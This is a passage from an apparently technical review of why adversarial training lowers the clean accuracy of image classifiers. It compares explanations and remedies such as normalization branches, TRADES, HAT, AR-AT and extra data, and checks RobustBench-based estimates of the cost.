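To remove this effect, Zhang and colleagues ran clean images through the adversarial branch and recorded new statistics. In every layer, these nearly matched the branch's statistics for adversarial images, while the learned scales and shifts differed considerably between the two branches. When the adversarial branch used the new clean-image statistics at test time, its AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 barely changed, from 46.19% to 46.55%. Accuracy fell to 9.16% when it used statistics copied from the clean branch, because those statistics went with the clean branch's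 scales and shifts. The clean branch's AutoAttack accuracy was zero with either set of statistics.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of statistics, recorded in an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, to compare adversarial images with images containing random noise. The Wasserstein distance from clean images was about the same for both when the noise was as large as the adversarial perturbation, although the noise was much less harmful.

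This result is evidence against the idea that adversarial images are hard to classify because of an unusual mean or variance. The images could still differ from clean ones in other ways, because statistics pooled over all classes can miss the most damaging changes. Suppose a channel is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, with equal numbers of each. An attack that reverses the sign for every image leaves the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, but it reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the sign from 100% to zero. The weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues behave the same way.

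Clean and adversarial images are very far apart by a stricter measure, which Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) use in *DDAD*. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images, so it can be at most 2. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the noise comparison mislabels 6% of the clean test images and all of the adversarial ones, so the set of images it mislabels puts the distance at 1.88 or more. The defence in *DDAD* exploits such differences by using a trained statistic to tell batches of adversarial images from clean ones, and sends only the suspicious images through a denoiser.

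They also prove that a classifier's error on adversarial images is at most its error on clean images plus the distance between the two domains. The bound also holds with clean and adversarial images swapped, so a large distance would allow a network to do well on adversarial images and badly on clean ones. Hou and Liu's results showed that adversarially trained networks do the opposite. So although the distance is large, it doesn't by itself explain the loss of clean accuracy.

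### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose that mixed training gives the network two tasks, accuracy on clean images and robustness, which work best with different values of the same weights. In their account, separate scales and shifts help because they give each task some weights of its own. If so, separate weights outside the normalization layers should help too.

They tested this with a network that had one set of batch normalization layers and two final linear layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. At 16/255, the adversarial output layer had 60.72% accuracy on clean images and 16.50% under AutoAttack, while the clean output layer had 91.43% and 1.30%. Separate normalization branches gave a similar split, although the adversarial branch was more robust than the adversarial output layer. Since both outputs shared the same statistics and nearly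 all the features, the conflict is more likely to be between the tasks than between the statistics.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept a single set of weights throughout and added a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the probabilities that the network predicts for a clean image and for its adversarial version. At 16/255, the penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60%, as high as with a separate adversarial branch, but it also brought the usual loss of clean accuracy, from 93.70% to 68.86%. Without the penalty, the network had apparently learned to classify clean images almost as an ordinary network does and to resist PGD without real robustness.

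The two-task hypothesis explains why extra weights for each kind of image help, and it fits Hou and Liu's budget-conditioned network. It is less useful for explaining why the tasks conflict, since a network could in principle learn one set of features that is both accurate and robust. Explaining the conflict requires an additional reason, such as limited capacity, too few training images, or useful features that attacks can reverse.

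### Removing normalization and aligning the domains

If batch normalization causes the drop in clean accuracy, removing it should help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*. Their method, NoFrost, trains a ResNet without normalization layers and gives clean and adversarial images equal weight in the loss. It standardizes each layer's weights instead, to keep the values inside the network stable. They trained on ImageNet at 8/255 and tested with 20-step PGD and a faster version of AutoAttack that includes two of its four attacks.

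| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack, two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26, ordinary | 72.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-26, mixed, batch normalization | 52.65 | 10.55 | 3.78 |
| ResNet-26, mixed, instance normalization | 56.78 | 11.06 | – |
| ResNet-26, NoFrost | 70.13 | 12.24 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50, mixed, batch normalization | 59.28 | 13.57 | 6.23 |
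| ResNet-50, NoFrost | 74.06 | 22.45 | 9.36 |

On ResNet-50, the loss of clean accuracy shrinks from 16.8 points to 2.0 while robustness improves. This is strong evidence that batch normalization can make mixed training much worse. On ResNet-26, instance normalization removes the blending of statistics but gains only 4.1 points of clean accuracy, while removing normalization altogether gains 17.5. This suggests that blended statistics are only part of the problem.

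NoFrost loses little clean accuracy but also gains little robustness. Its ResNet-50 still mislabels more than 90% of ImageNet images under the two strongest attacks in the table's last column. It might lose more clean accuracy if it were trained to resist attacks as well as Xie and Yuille's networks do. The robust accuracies are not comparable, though, because Xie and Yuille used a larger perturbation budget but tested only with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class.

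Wang and colleagues also tried settings between the clean and adversarial branches of a ResNet-26 with separate layers. With the layers set fully to the clean branch, the network had 69.71% accuracy on clean images and 0% under the cross-entropy version of PGD from AutoAttack. Nine tenths of the way to the adversarial branch, its clean accuracy was 57.08% and its accuracy under attack was 6.27%. NoFrost, which has no normalization, scored 70.13% and 6.34% in one setting, so it combined high clean accuracy with modest robustness, which blending the two branches failed to do.

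Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, measured the distance between the domains more directly. They took methods for adapting a classifier to a new domain and applied them to the network's final scores. Their training loss penalizes differences between clean and adversarial images in the average and covariance of these scores, and a third term pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. They trained with a one-step attack and measured the remaining distance between average scores at a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

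| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Distance between clean and PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.1% | 5.287 |
| Mixed, one-step attack | 90.9% | 7.4% | 2.909 |
| Provably robust training | 76.9% | 66.8% | 0.101 |
| Mixed with domain adaptation | 85.5% | 68.6% | 0.019 |

Domain adaptation almost eliminated the distance between the final scores for clean and attacked images and greatly improved robustness, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 points compared with plain mixed training. Provably robust training, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, also brought the scores close together and had the lowest clean accuracy. These results are consistent with the idea that a network must ignore information to give clean and attacked images the same scores. The two-domain hypothesis predicts the opposite, at least for distance in the final scores.

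The results on the other datasets are less clear. With multi-step training at 4/255, domain adaptation left clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 83.4% and raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2%. On CIFAR-100 it raised clean accuracy from 55.4% to 59.4%, slightly above ordinary training, and accuracy under PGD from 24.0% to 30.9%. Song and colleagues used small networks that had low accuracy even with ordinary training, and they could not test with AutoAttack, which came out two years later. Their method also uses clean images in its loss. If the multi-step baseline used only adversarial images, as in Mądry and colleagues' method, some of the gain on CIFAR-100 may come from the clean images rather than from aligning the domains.

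### Useful features that break under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offer a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature robust if it still predicts the label after the worst change the attack budget allows, and non-robust if it predicts the label on clean images but an attack can reverse it. In the earlier model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore useful but brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues extend that model to real photographs. Their account doesn't require an attack to change the overall statistics of the images.

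Their relabelling experiment tests whether non-robust features really carry information about the classes. It works as follows:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say cat.
2. Attack an ordinary network until it labels the image "cat", keeping the change small enough that a person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat" and put it in a new training set.
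4. Train a new network on these images alone, in the ordinary way, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The labels in the new training set look wrong to a person, and the visible animal doesn't help predict them. Yet the new network classifies clean test images correctly far more often than chance. It can only have learned this from the small changes, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a second version, a fixed rule determines the new class from the original one. The visible animal then also predicts the training label, but relying on it gives the wrong answer on test images.

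The experiment is some evidence against the two-domain hypothesis, which attributes the loss of clean accuracy to poor transfer from adversarial images to clean ones. The network trained only on adversarial images, with labels that looked wrong, yet it learned something that transferred to clean images. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mainly contains the features used by a robust network. Training on that set without any attacks produced some robustness, which suggests that robustness can come from removing features from the data.

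Neither experiment measures how much of the drop in clean accuracy comes from losing non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use these features but exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights, which it calls adversarial bugs. Removing a blind spot needn't take away any useful information, so the loss of non-robust features doesn't explain why resistance to these attacks would lower clean accuracy.

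In another experiment, Xie and Yuille took the ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalization layers on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, recovering about two thirds of the 16.6 points lost to adversarial training. The other layers therefore still held most of the information needed for clean images. When they instead retrained the normalization layers of an ordinary network on adversarial images, its accuracy under PGD was zero.

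The recovery could come from better statistics or from a new scale and shift. The scale and shift are more likely, because Zhang and colleagues found that clean and adversarial images gave nearly the same statistics once they passed through the same branch. The retrained layers could turn some channels up and others down, bringing back brittle features that adversarial training had suppressed. Zhang and colleagues' clean branch lost nearly all its robustness, which suggests that the gain in clean accuracy would reduce resistance to attack. If so, blended statistics explain some of the damage in mixed training with batch normalization, but they cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy from training on adversarial images alone, which involves no blending. The suppression of brittle features explains that loss better, including the 5.9 points that retraining the normalization layers did not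 recover. Those points probably reflect features that the other layers never learned.

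## Changes to the training objective and data that lower the cost

If a suspected cause of the loss in clean accuracy is real, removing it should raise clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy. Many changes to training raise one accuracy and lower the other, but changing the perturbation budget does that too, so such changes are weak evidence about the cause. Changes that raise at least one accuracy without lowering the other are more informative.

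### Natural error and boundary error

The 2019 paper in which Zhang and colleagues split robust error into natural and boundary error also introduces TRADES, a training method based on the split. An image adds to the robust error if the network mislabels any version of it within the budget, including the unaltered one. Either the network mislabels the unaltered image, which is a natural error, or it labels that image correctly and mislabels another version, which is a boundary error. No image can be both, so

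robust error = natural error + boundary error.

PGD training lowers the total without distinguishing the two parts. TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) is the network's list of probabilities for the image x, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the weight on agreement between the clean and adversarial outputs. The attack searches for the version of the image whose prediction differs most from the clean one, without using the correct label. Both this difference and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the search has to start from a tiny random offset.

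An invented two-class example shows the effect of β, the weight on the divergence. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the adversarial one, for a clean loss of 0.11 and a divergence of 0.23. Network B gives 0.7 on both, for a clean loss of 0.36 and a divergence of zero. At β = 1, A has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.36. At β = 6, A's total rises to 1.46 while B's stays at 0.36, so training favors B, which is less confident on the clean image but gives the same prediction on both.

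Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. The results, in percent, were:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 12.09 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 16.18 | 34.15 |
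| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

As β rises, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4, while raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST, clean accuracy varies by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β.

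Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between clean and robust accuracy with a single input value between 0 and 1, where the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push an input into the next strip, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. Raising β moves TRADES from the first classifier towards the second. In this example the attack changes the true label, whereas the perturbations usually allowed on photographs are too small to do so. The example is therefore better at explaining what β does than why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on photographs.

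### TRADES against a change of budget

With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, TRADES at β = 1 seemed to improve on PGD training, with 88.64% accuracy on clean images and 49.14% under PGD attack, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for PGD training. Part of such a gain can come from when training stops. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) describes how robust accuracy on test images tends to fall late in adversarial training while clean accuracy keeps rising. Rice and colleagues found that stopping PGD training early could match much of TRADES's improvement.

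Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) compared the methods under one protocol in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained more than 150 networks, kept the most robust version from each run, and tested with two attacks from AutoAttack and one other strong attack. All rows below except the last use WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, without extra data. MART is a variant that puts more weight on images the network mislabels.

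| Training | Clean | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255, ten steps | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| PGD, four steps | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| PGD, attack that maximizes divergence from the clean output | 88.21% | 48.53% |
| PGD, budget of 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |
| TRADES, 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% |
| MART, 8/255 | 80.51% | 51.93% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 84.41% | 52.10% |
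| PGD, network twice as wide and 18 layers deeper | 87.22% | 53.24% |

PGD training at 9.6/255 is about as robust as TRADES at 8/255 and has slightly higher clean accuracy, which supports the objection that TRADES mostly moves a network along the existing trade-off. But TRADES at 8.8/255 is one point more robust than PGD training at 9.6/255 and only 0.7 points less accurate on clean images, so the objection isn't conclusive. Clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points across ten runs of the baseline, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance. Any real advantage of TRADES here is around one point.

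The larger network gains 2.4 points in both clean and robust accuracy, which no change of budget achieved. This supports the idea that limited capacity causes some of the loss of clean accuracy, though only a modest part of the roughly 11-point gap between PGD training and ordinary training. Weight averaging adds 1.3 points of robust accuracy with no clear change in clean accuracy. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, so its effect depends on the rest of the training setup.

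### Margins wider than robustness needs

To withstand an attack with budget ε, a network needs a margin of ε around each image, but a wider margin can cause errors on clean images. Suppose the training images of cats lie at one point on a line and those of dogs begin 4ε away. A boundary anywhere from ε to 3ε from the cats protects both classes. A boundary at 3.5ε gives the cats a wider margin than they need and mislabels a new, clean photograph of a dog at 3.4ε.

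Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, found that adversarial training widens margins too much along certain adversarial directions, and argue that this lowers accuracy. Their remedy, HAT, adds a "helper" example for each training image. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it as TRADES with an extra term. The helper doubles the adversarial change,

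x_helper = x + 2(x_adv − x),

and has a deliberately wrong label, chosen with the help of a network trained only on clean images. The original label still applies at x_adv, so the loss is lowest when the boundary falls between the adversarial image and the helper.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without loss of robustness. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, HAT has 59.19% clean accuracy and 23.75% under AutoAttack. The comparison with TRADES depends on who trained the TRADES network. One group's TRADES network got 55.39% and 24.51%, so HAT would gain 3.8 points on clean images and lose 0.8 under attack. Another group's got 54.74% and 23.60%, so HAT would be better on both.

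*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also finds excessive margins and calls them a partial cause of the trade-off. Its remedy uses a teacher network, and HAT uses an ordinary network to choose labels. Either extra network could account for some of the improvement, so the results don't isolate the effect of the margin.

### Weaker attacks on images near a boundary

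Some training images lie so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change makes the network mislabel them. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much these images contribute to robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8/255, then identified the images that the network labelled correctly but mislabelled under an attack of at most 0.8/255. Reducing the training attack on those images to 0.8/255, or removing it, barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitably chosen small attack on them raised clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness.

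They conclude that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary complicate the boundary for no benefit. They attribute this to the network's internal responses failing to follow changes in the input, which they call misalignment. The experiment also allows a simpler explanation. If a change of 0.8/255 can flip the network's prediction on an image, that prediction is far from robust at 8/255, so training on full-strength attacks on such images may reduce clean accuracy without making the predictions robust.

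Their method, RAAT, weakens the attack on images near the boundary and adds a second term to the loss. For each photograph, the algorithm makes two versions with ordinary augmentation, ẋ and ẍ, and attacks each to get ẋ′ and ẍ′. It then blends the two attacked images and asks the network to predict the same blend of its two clean predictions:

f(λẋ′ + (1 − λ)ẍ′) ≈ λf(ẋ) + (1 − λ)f(ẍ),

where λ is between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues show that, for small changes, this penalizes the second and higher derivatives of the network's output. The output may therefore change steadily as the input changes, but it should not bend. TRADES, by contrast, pushes the output to stay the same.

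On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT raises clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, averaged over three runs. With WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy rises by 0.8 points and clean accuracy stays the same. These gains are small compared with the roughly ten points of clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Cons-AT, an earlier method that trains the model to make similar predictions on attacked versions of two augmentations, reached 83.42% and 47.72% with ResNet-18 in the same tests. Most of the improvement over PGD training therefore doesn't depend on what is new in RAAT, and the results are only weak evidence that misalignment is a major cause of the loss in clean accuracy.

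### Pulling adversarial images towards clean ones

TRADES trains a network to give similar final outputs for a clean image and its adversarial version. A related approach adds a penalty on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two images, z for the clean one and z′ for the adversarial one. A representation here is the list of values that a layer produces. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) identifies two problems with this penalty.

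The first problem, which they call gradient conflict, is that the penalty and the classification loss pushed more than 40% of the weights in opposite directions. Training can shrink the penalty by moving z′ towards z or z towards z′, but the second damages a useful clean representation. Their method, AR-AT, therefore treats z as a constant when it computes the gradient of the penalty, so that only z′ moves. The second problem is that batch normalization blends the statistics of clean and adversarial images. AR-AT gives clean images separate normalization layers during training but uses the adversarial layers for every image at test time. Unlike AdvProp, it therefore produces one classifier that needs no information about which images are adversarial.

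Waseda and colleagues added the two changes separately to a ResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, in percent. The last column is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss on CIFAR-10. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and negative when they conflict.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Gradient similarity |
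|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty alone | 82.93 / 46.50 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 0.06 |
| Treat z as constant | 82.47 / 45.21 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 0.68 |
| Separate normalization | 84.35 / 47.96 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 0.59 |

Treating z as constant largely removes the gradient conflict, but on CIFAR-10 it slightly lowers both clean and adversarial accuracy. Separate normalization raises both, even though the gradients remain nearly unrelated. Gradient conflict alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of clean accuracy well. On CIFAR-100, treating z as constant slightly raises both accuracies even without separate normalization. Waseda and colleagues suggest that this change doesn't help reliably without separate normalization because it weakens the penalty and lets clean and adversarial representations drift further apart.

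The full method adds a small network that predicts z from z′, which makes training steadier, and applies the penalty to several late layers. The next table compares this method with the other remedies on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. LBGAT trains an ordinary network alongside the robust one and makes the robust network's outputs on adversarial images match the ordinary network's outputs on clean ones.

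| Method | Figures from | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Wang and colleagues | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| PGD | Waseda and colleagues | 55.82% | 19.50% |
| TRADES | Wang and colleagues | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| TRADES | Waseda and colleagues | 54.74% | 23.60% |
| HAT | Wang and colleagues | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| RAAT | Wang and colleagues | 58.53% | 25.65% |
| LBGAT | Waseda and colleagues | 65.87% | 23.19% |
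| AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 67.51% | 23.38% |
| AR-AT with averaged weights | Waseda and colleagues | 67.17% | 24.36% |

The two PGD baselines differ by 5.5 points under AutoAttack. AR-AT beats the weaker one on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with the stronger one, it gains 11 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Averaging AR-AT's weights reduces that loss to 0.7 points, though the baseline would probably also improve with averaging. On CIFAR-10, AR-AT reaches 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% robust accuracy, both higher than either paper's PGD baseline. Hou and Liu's ordinary ResNet-18 scored 75.42% on CIFAR-100, so AR-AT reduces the loss of clean accuracy on that dataset from about 19 points to about 8.

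Both papers also rank methods by the sum or average of clean and robust accuracy, which can hide how a method trades one for the other. For example, HAT averages 41.47% and a method called TE averages 41.38% (56.45% clean and 26.30% robust), but they differ by more than 2.5 points in both clean and robust accuracy.

The large gains of AR-AT and LBGAT probably come from guidance by a nearly ordinary classifier during training on adversarial images. In AR-AT, this classifier is the shared network with its clean normalization layers switched on. Tested that way, it scores 92.84% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 1.98% under PGD. Waseda and colleagues attribute LBGAT's success to its separate networks, which avoid gradient conflict and blended statistics. Another possible explanation is that the guidance leads the robust classifier to learn useful features it would otherwise miss. That would fit the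 theory in which adversarial training does not push a network to learn a class's second feature, even though it could make that feature robust. If clean accuracy fell only because the network lost features that no training can make robust, recovering 11 points of it on CIFAR-100 should have reduced robustness much more.

### Half a million more photographs

If adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the training set is too small, more images should raise both clean and robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. They labelled the photographs with an ordinary classifier, as in robust self-training. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with several controls. The second column of the table counts an image each time it is used in training.

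| Training images | Images processed | Clean | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 10 million | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| CIFAR-10 only | 20 million | 83.11% | 50.16% |
| With 500,000 extra | 10 million | 89.74% | 57.37% |
| With 500,000 extra | 20 million | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| With 500,000 extra | 40 million | 91.09% | 56.98% |

For the same number of processed images, the extra photographs add 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 6.6 points of robust accuracy. Doubling the training length without them doesn't help. On 32 specialized processor cores, the standard runs took about two hours with the extra images and an hour and a half without. These times don't include the work of collecting and labelling the photographs.

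This is a large gain on both measures and supports the finite-sample account, but part of the accuracy loss remains unexplained. An ordinary classifier that Gowal and colleagues used for labelling scored 95.86%, so the extra photographs recovered a little over half of an 11-point loss. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images would give a slightly higher baseline, as one did in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment.

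Adding still more photographs did not further improve clean accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues collected their own sets, clean accuracy was 90.95% with 200,000 extra images, 90.68% with 500,000 and 91.00% with a million, while robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89%. More data might still recover the rest of the lost clean accuracy, because the larger sets in this test included less suitable photographs. The algorithm chose those that an ordinary classifier found most typical of each class, so it had to accept less typical ones as the sets grew. The labels also complicate the test, because they carry some of an ordinary classifier's knowledge into adversarial training, much as LBGAT's teacher does.

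The remaining loss in clean accuracy depends on the attack and the dataset. Gowal and colleagues also trained a much larger network with TRADES, averaged weights and a smoother activation function. Under an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 on CIFAR-10, training on extra photographs raised its clean accuracy from 90.90% to 94.74%, about a point below the ordinary classifier, and its robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53%. On CIFAR-100 at the usual ℓ∞ budget, clean accuracy rose from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. The clean accuracy is still about 9 points below that of Hou and Liu's ordinary WideResNet, which is a smaller network.

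### Averaging a robust and an ordinary network

Another way to avoid the conflict is to train two networks and average their probabilities, with a weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one. Suppose that, on every version of an image within the budget, the robust network gives the correct class a probability at least m higher than any other class. At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary network certain of a wrong class. The average still favors the correct class if

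αm > 1 − α.

With α = 0.8, this requires m to be above 0.25. By the same threshold, the ordinary network can correct the robust one on a clean image if the robust network ranks a wrong class above the correct one by less than 0.25 and the ordinary network gives the correct class a probability of 1.

Suppose a robust network has 85% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. On 10 of every 100 clean images, it is wrong by less than 0.25. On 3 of every 100, it stays correct under every attack, but its lead can fall below 0.25. Averaging the two networks' scores could then raise clean accuracy to as much as 95% while keeping robust accuracy at 47% or more. The method works to the extent that the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS, one such method, transforms the robust network's scores to widen this difference before averaging.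 Neither network needs further training, but every image has to pass through both.

Averaging would not help in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the robust classifier relies on a single feature that is always +1 or −1. That classifier is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, so no threshold separates the two cases. Where averaging does help, at least part of the conflict comes from using one network for both clean and adversarial images. AR-AT's results suggest that training can reduce even this conflict, since AR-AT performed better when its clean and adversarial branches shared all their layers except normalization than when they were separate networks.

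## The size of the cost across published models and kinds of data

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new robust network with older robust networks and leave out ordinary ones, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by 2 points or 10. Comparing many published robust networks with ordinary ones gives an overall figure, but it depends heavily on which ordinary network is used as the reference.

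### What RobustBench accepts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of downloadable robust networks. They accept only classifiers whose output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the image, that always give the same output for the same image, and that don't run an optimization to classify it. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the network's errors. They test each accepted classifier with AutoAttack, and outsiders can submit stronger attacks.

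The main tracks cover ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the leading entries, with accuracies in percent. In a name like WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier. Swin-L is a large vision transformer.

| Track | Leading network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
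| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

Bunzel names a different leader on every track, each a network modified with a method called MeanSparse. He reports 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 leader, while Croce and colleagues list 73.10%. His figure is the AutoAttack result, so the lower one probably comes from a stronger attack. He also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard doesn't cover methods from 2025 and 2026.

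### Four ways to choose the ordinary network

Bunzel's VanillaBench (July 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with several reference points. Some are the best result, the median, and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark results, each taken with and without models that used extra training data. Another is the best result published up to the year of the robust model. The last is the accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one if nobody has published a figure for the exact architecture. The table gives the mean loss in clean accuracy in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets where it differs from the second column.

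| Track | Models | Against the best | Against the median | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 (96) | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

A robust network's accuracy gap to the best known classifier is its gap to an ordinary network of the same architecture plus that ordinary network's gap to the best classifier. The second gap would exist without any adversarial training. On ImageNet the two gaps average 8.52 and 9.36 points, so more than half of the 17.88-point total comes from differences in architecture and training data. The best ImageNet classifier on the list, CoCa, is an image-text foundation model that scores 91.0%, while the median matched ordinary network scores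 83.12%.

Leaving out models that used extra data hardly changes these gaps, but the filter may miss some of them. The best ImageNet accuracy after filtering is 91.0%, which suggests that the filter didn't remove CoCa. Bunzel warns that the site's label for extra data misses some forms of pretraining. Matching models by year also makes little difference, because the best CIFAR-10 classifier had already reached 99.37% by 2019.

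The choice of reference matters just as much for a single network. The WideResNet-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra photographs has 89.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is 5.1 points below RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (94.78%), 6.3 below the figure Bunzel uses for the same architecture (96.0%), and 9.8 below the best known classifier (99.5%). The gap to the best classifier could matter to a company choosing a product, but comparing networks with the same architecture is a much better way to measure the effect of adversarial training.

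### Errors and mismatches in the comparison

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points is too high, because at least some of the baselines seem to come from the wrong dataset. Bunzel reports a cost of 20.21 points for a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy. This implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which he gives elsewhere for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. His ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest cost on the track, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same mistake, since adding it to the 60.86% clean accuracy that Croce and colleagues list for a WideResNet-70-16 also gives 95.34%. Using 80.75% as the baseline for all six WideResNet-70-16 entries would lower the mean cost to about 15.2 points. The exact matches avoid the problem and give a mean of 13.96 points, but they include only ten models.

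The ImageNet figure has a smaller error in the other direction. The 29 robust networks in RobustBench's ImageNet table average 73.01% clean accuracy. Including the ordinary ResNet-50 listed at the bottom of the table raises the average to 73.12%, exactly the mean Bunzel reports for his 30 robust models. He seems to have counted the ordinary network as robust. That would also explain why one of his ImageNet models is 0.39 points more accurate than its baseline, since RobustBench measured the ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.52%, slightly above the usual published figure of about 76.1%. Without that network, the mean cost on ImageNet is about 8.8 points.

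Some of the ImageNet matches are only close, although Bunzel counts them all as exact. RobustBench's list includes networks with a redesigned first stage and a MixedNUTS classifier that combines two networks, and standard libraries have no normally trained counterpart for either.

Even with identical architectures, the ordinary network may have had a different training recipe. Bunzel uses 93.02% as the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while Hou and Liu's scored 95.09%, so the choice of recipe alone can change the measured drop in clean accuracy by about 2 points. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately uses ordinary networks trained with the original recipes instead of newer ones that give higher accuracy. This makes the drop look smaller, because he compares them with robust networks trained with modern techniques.

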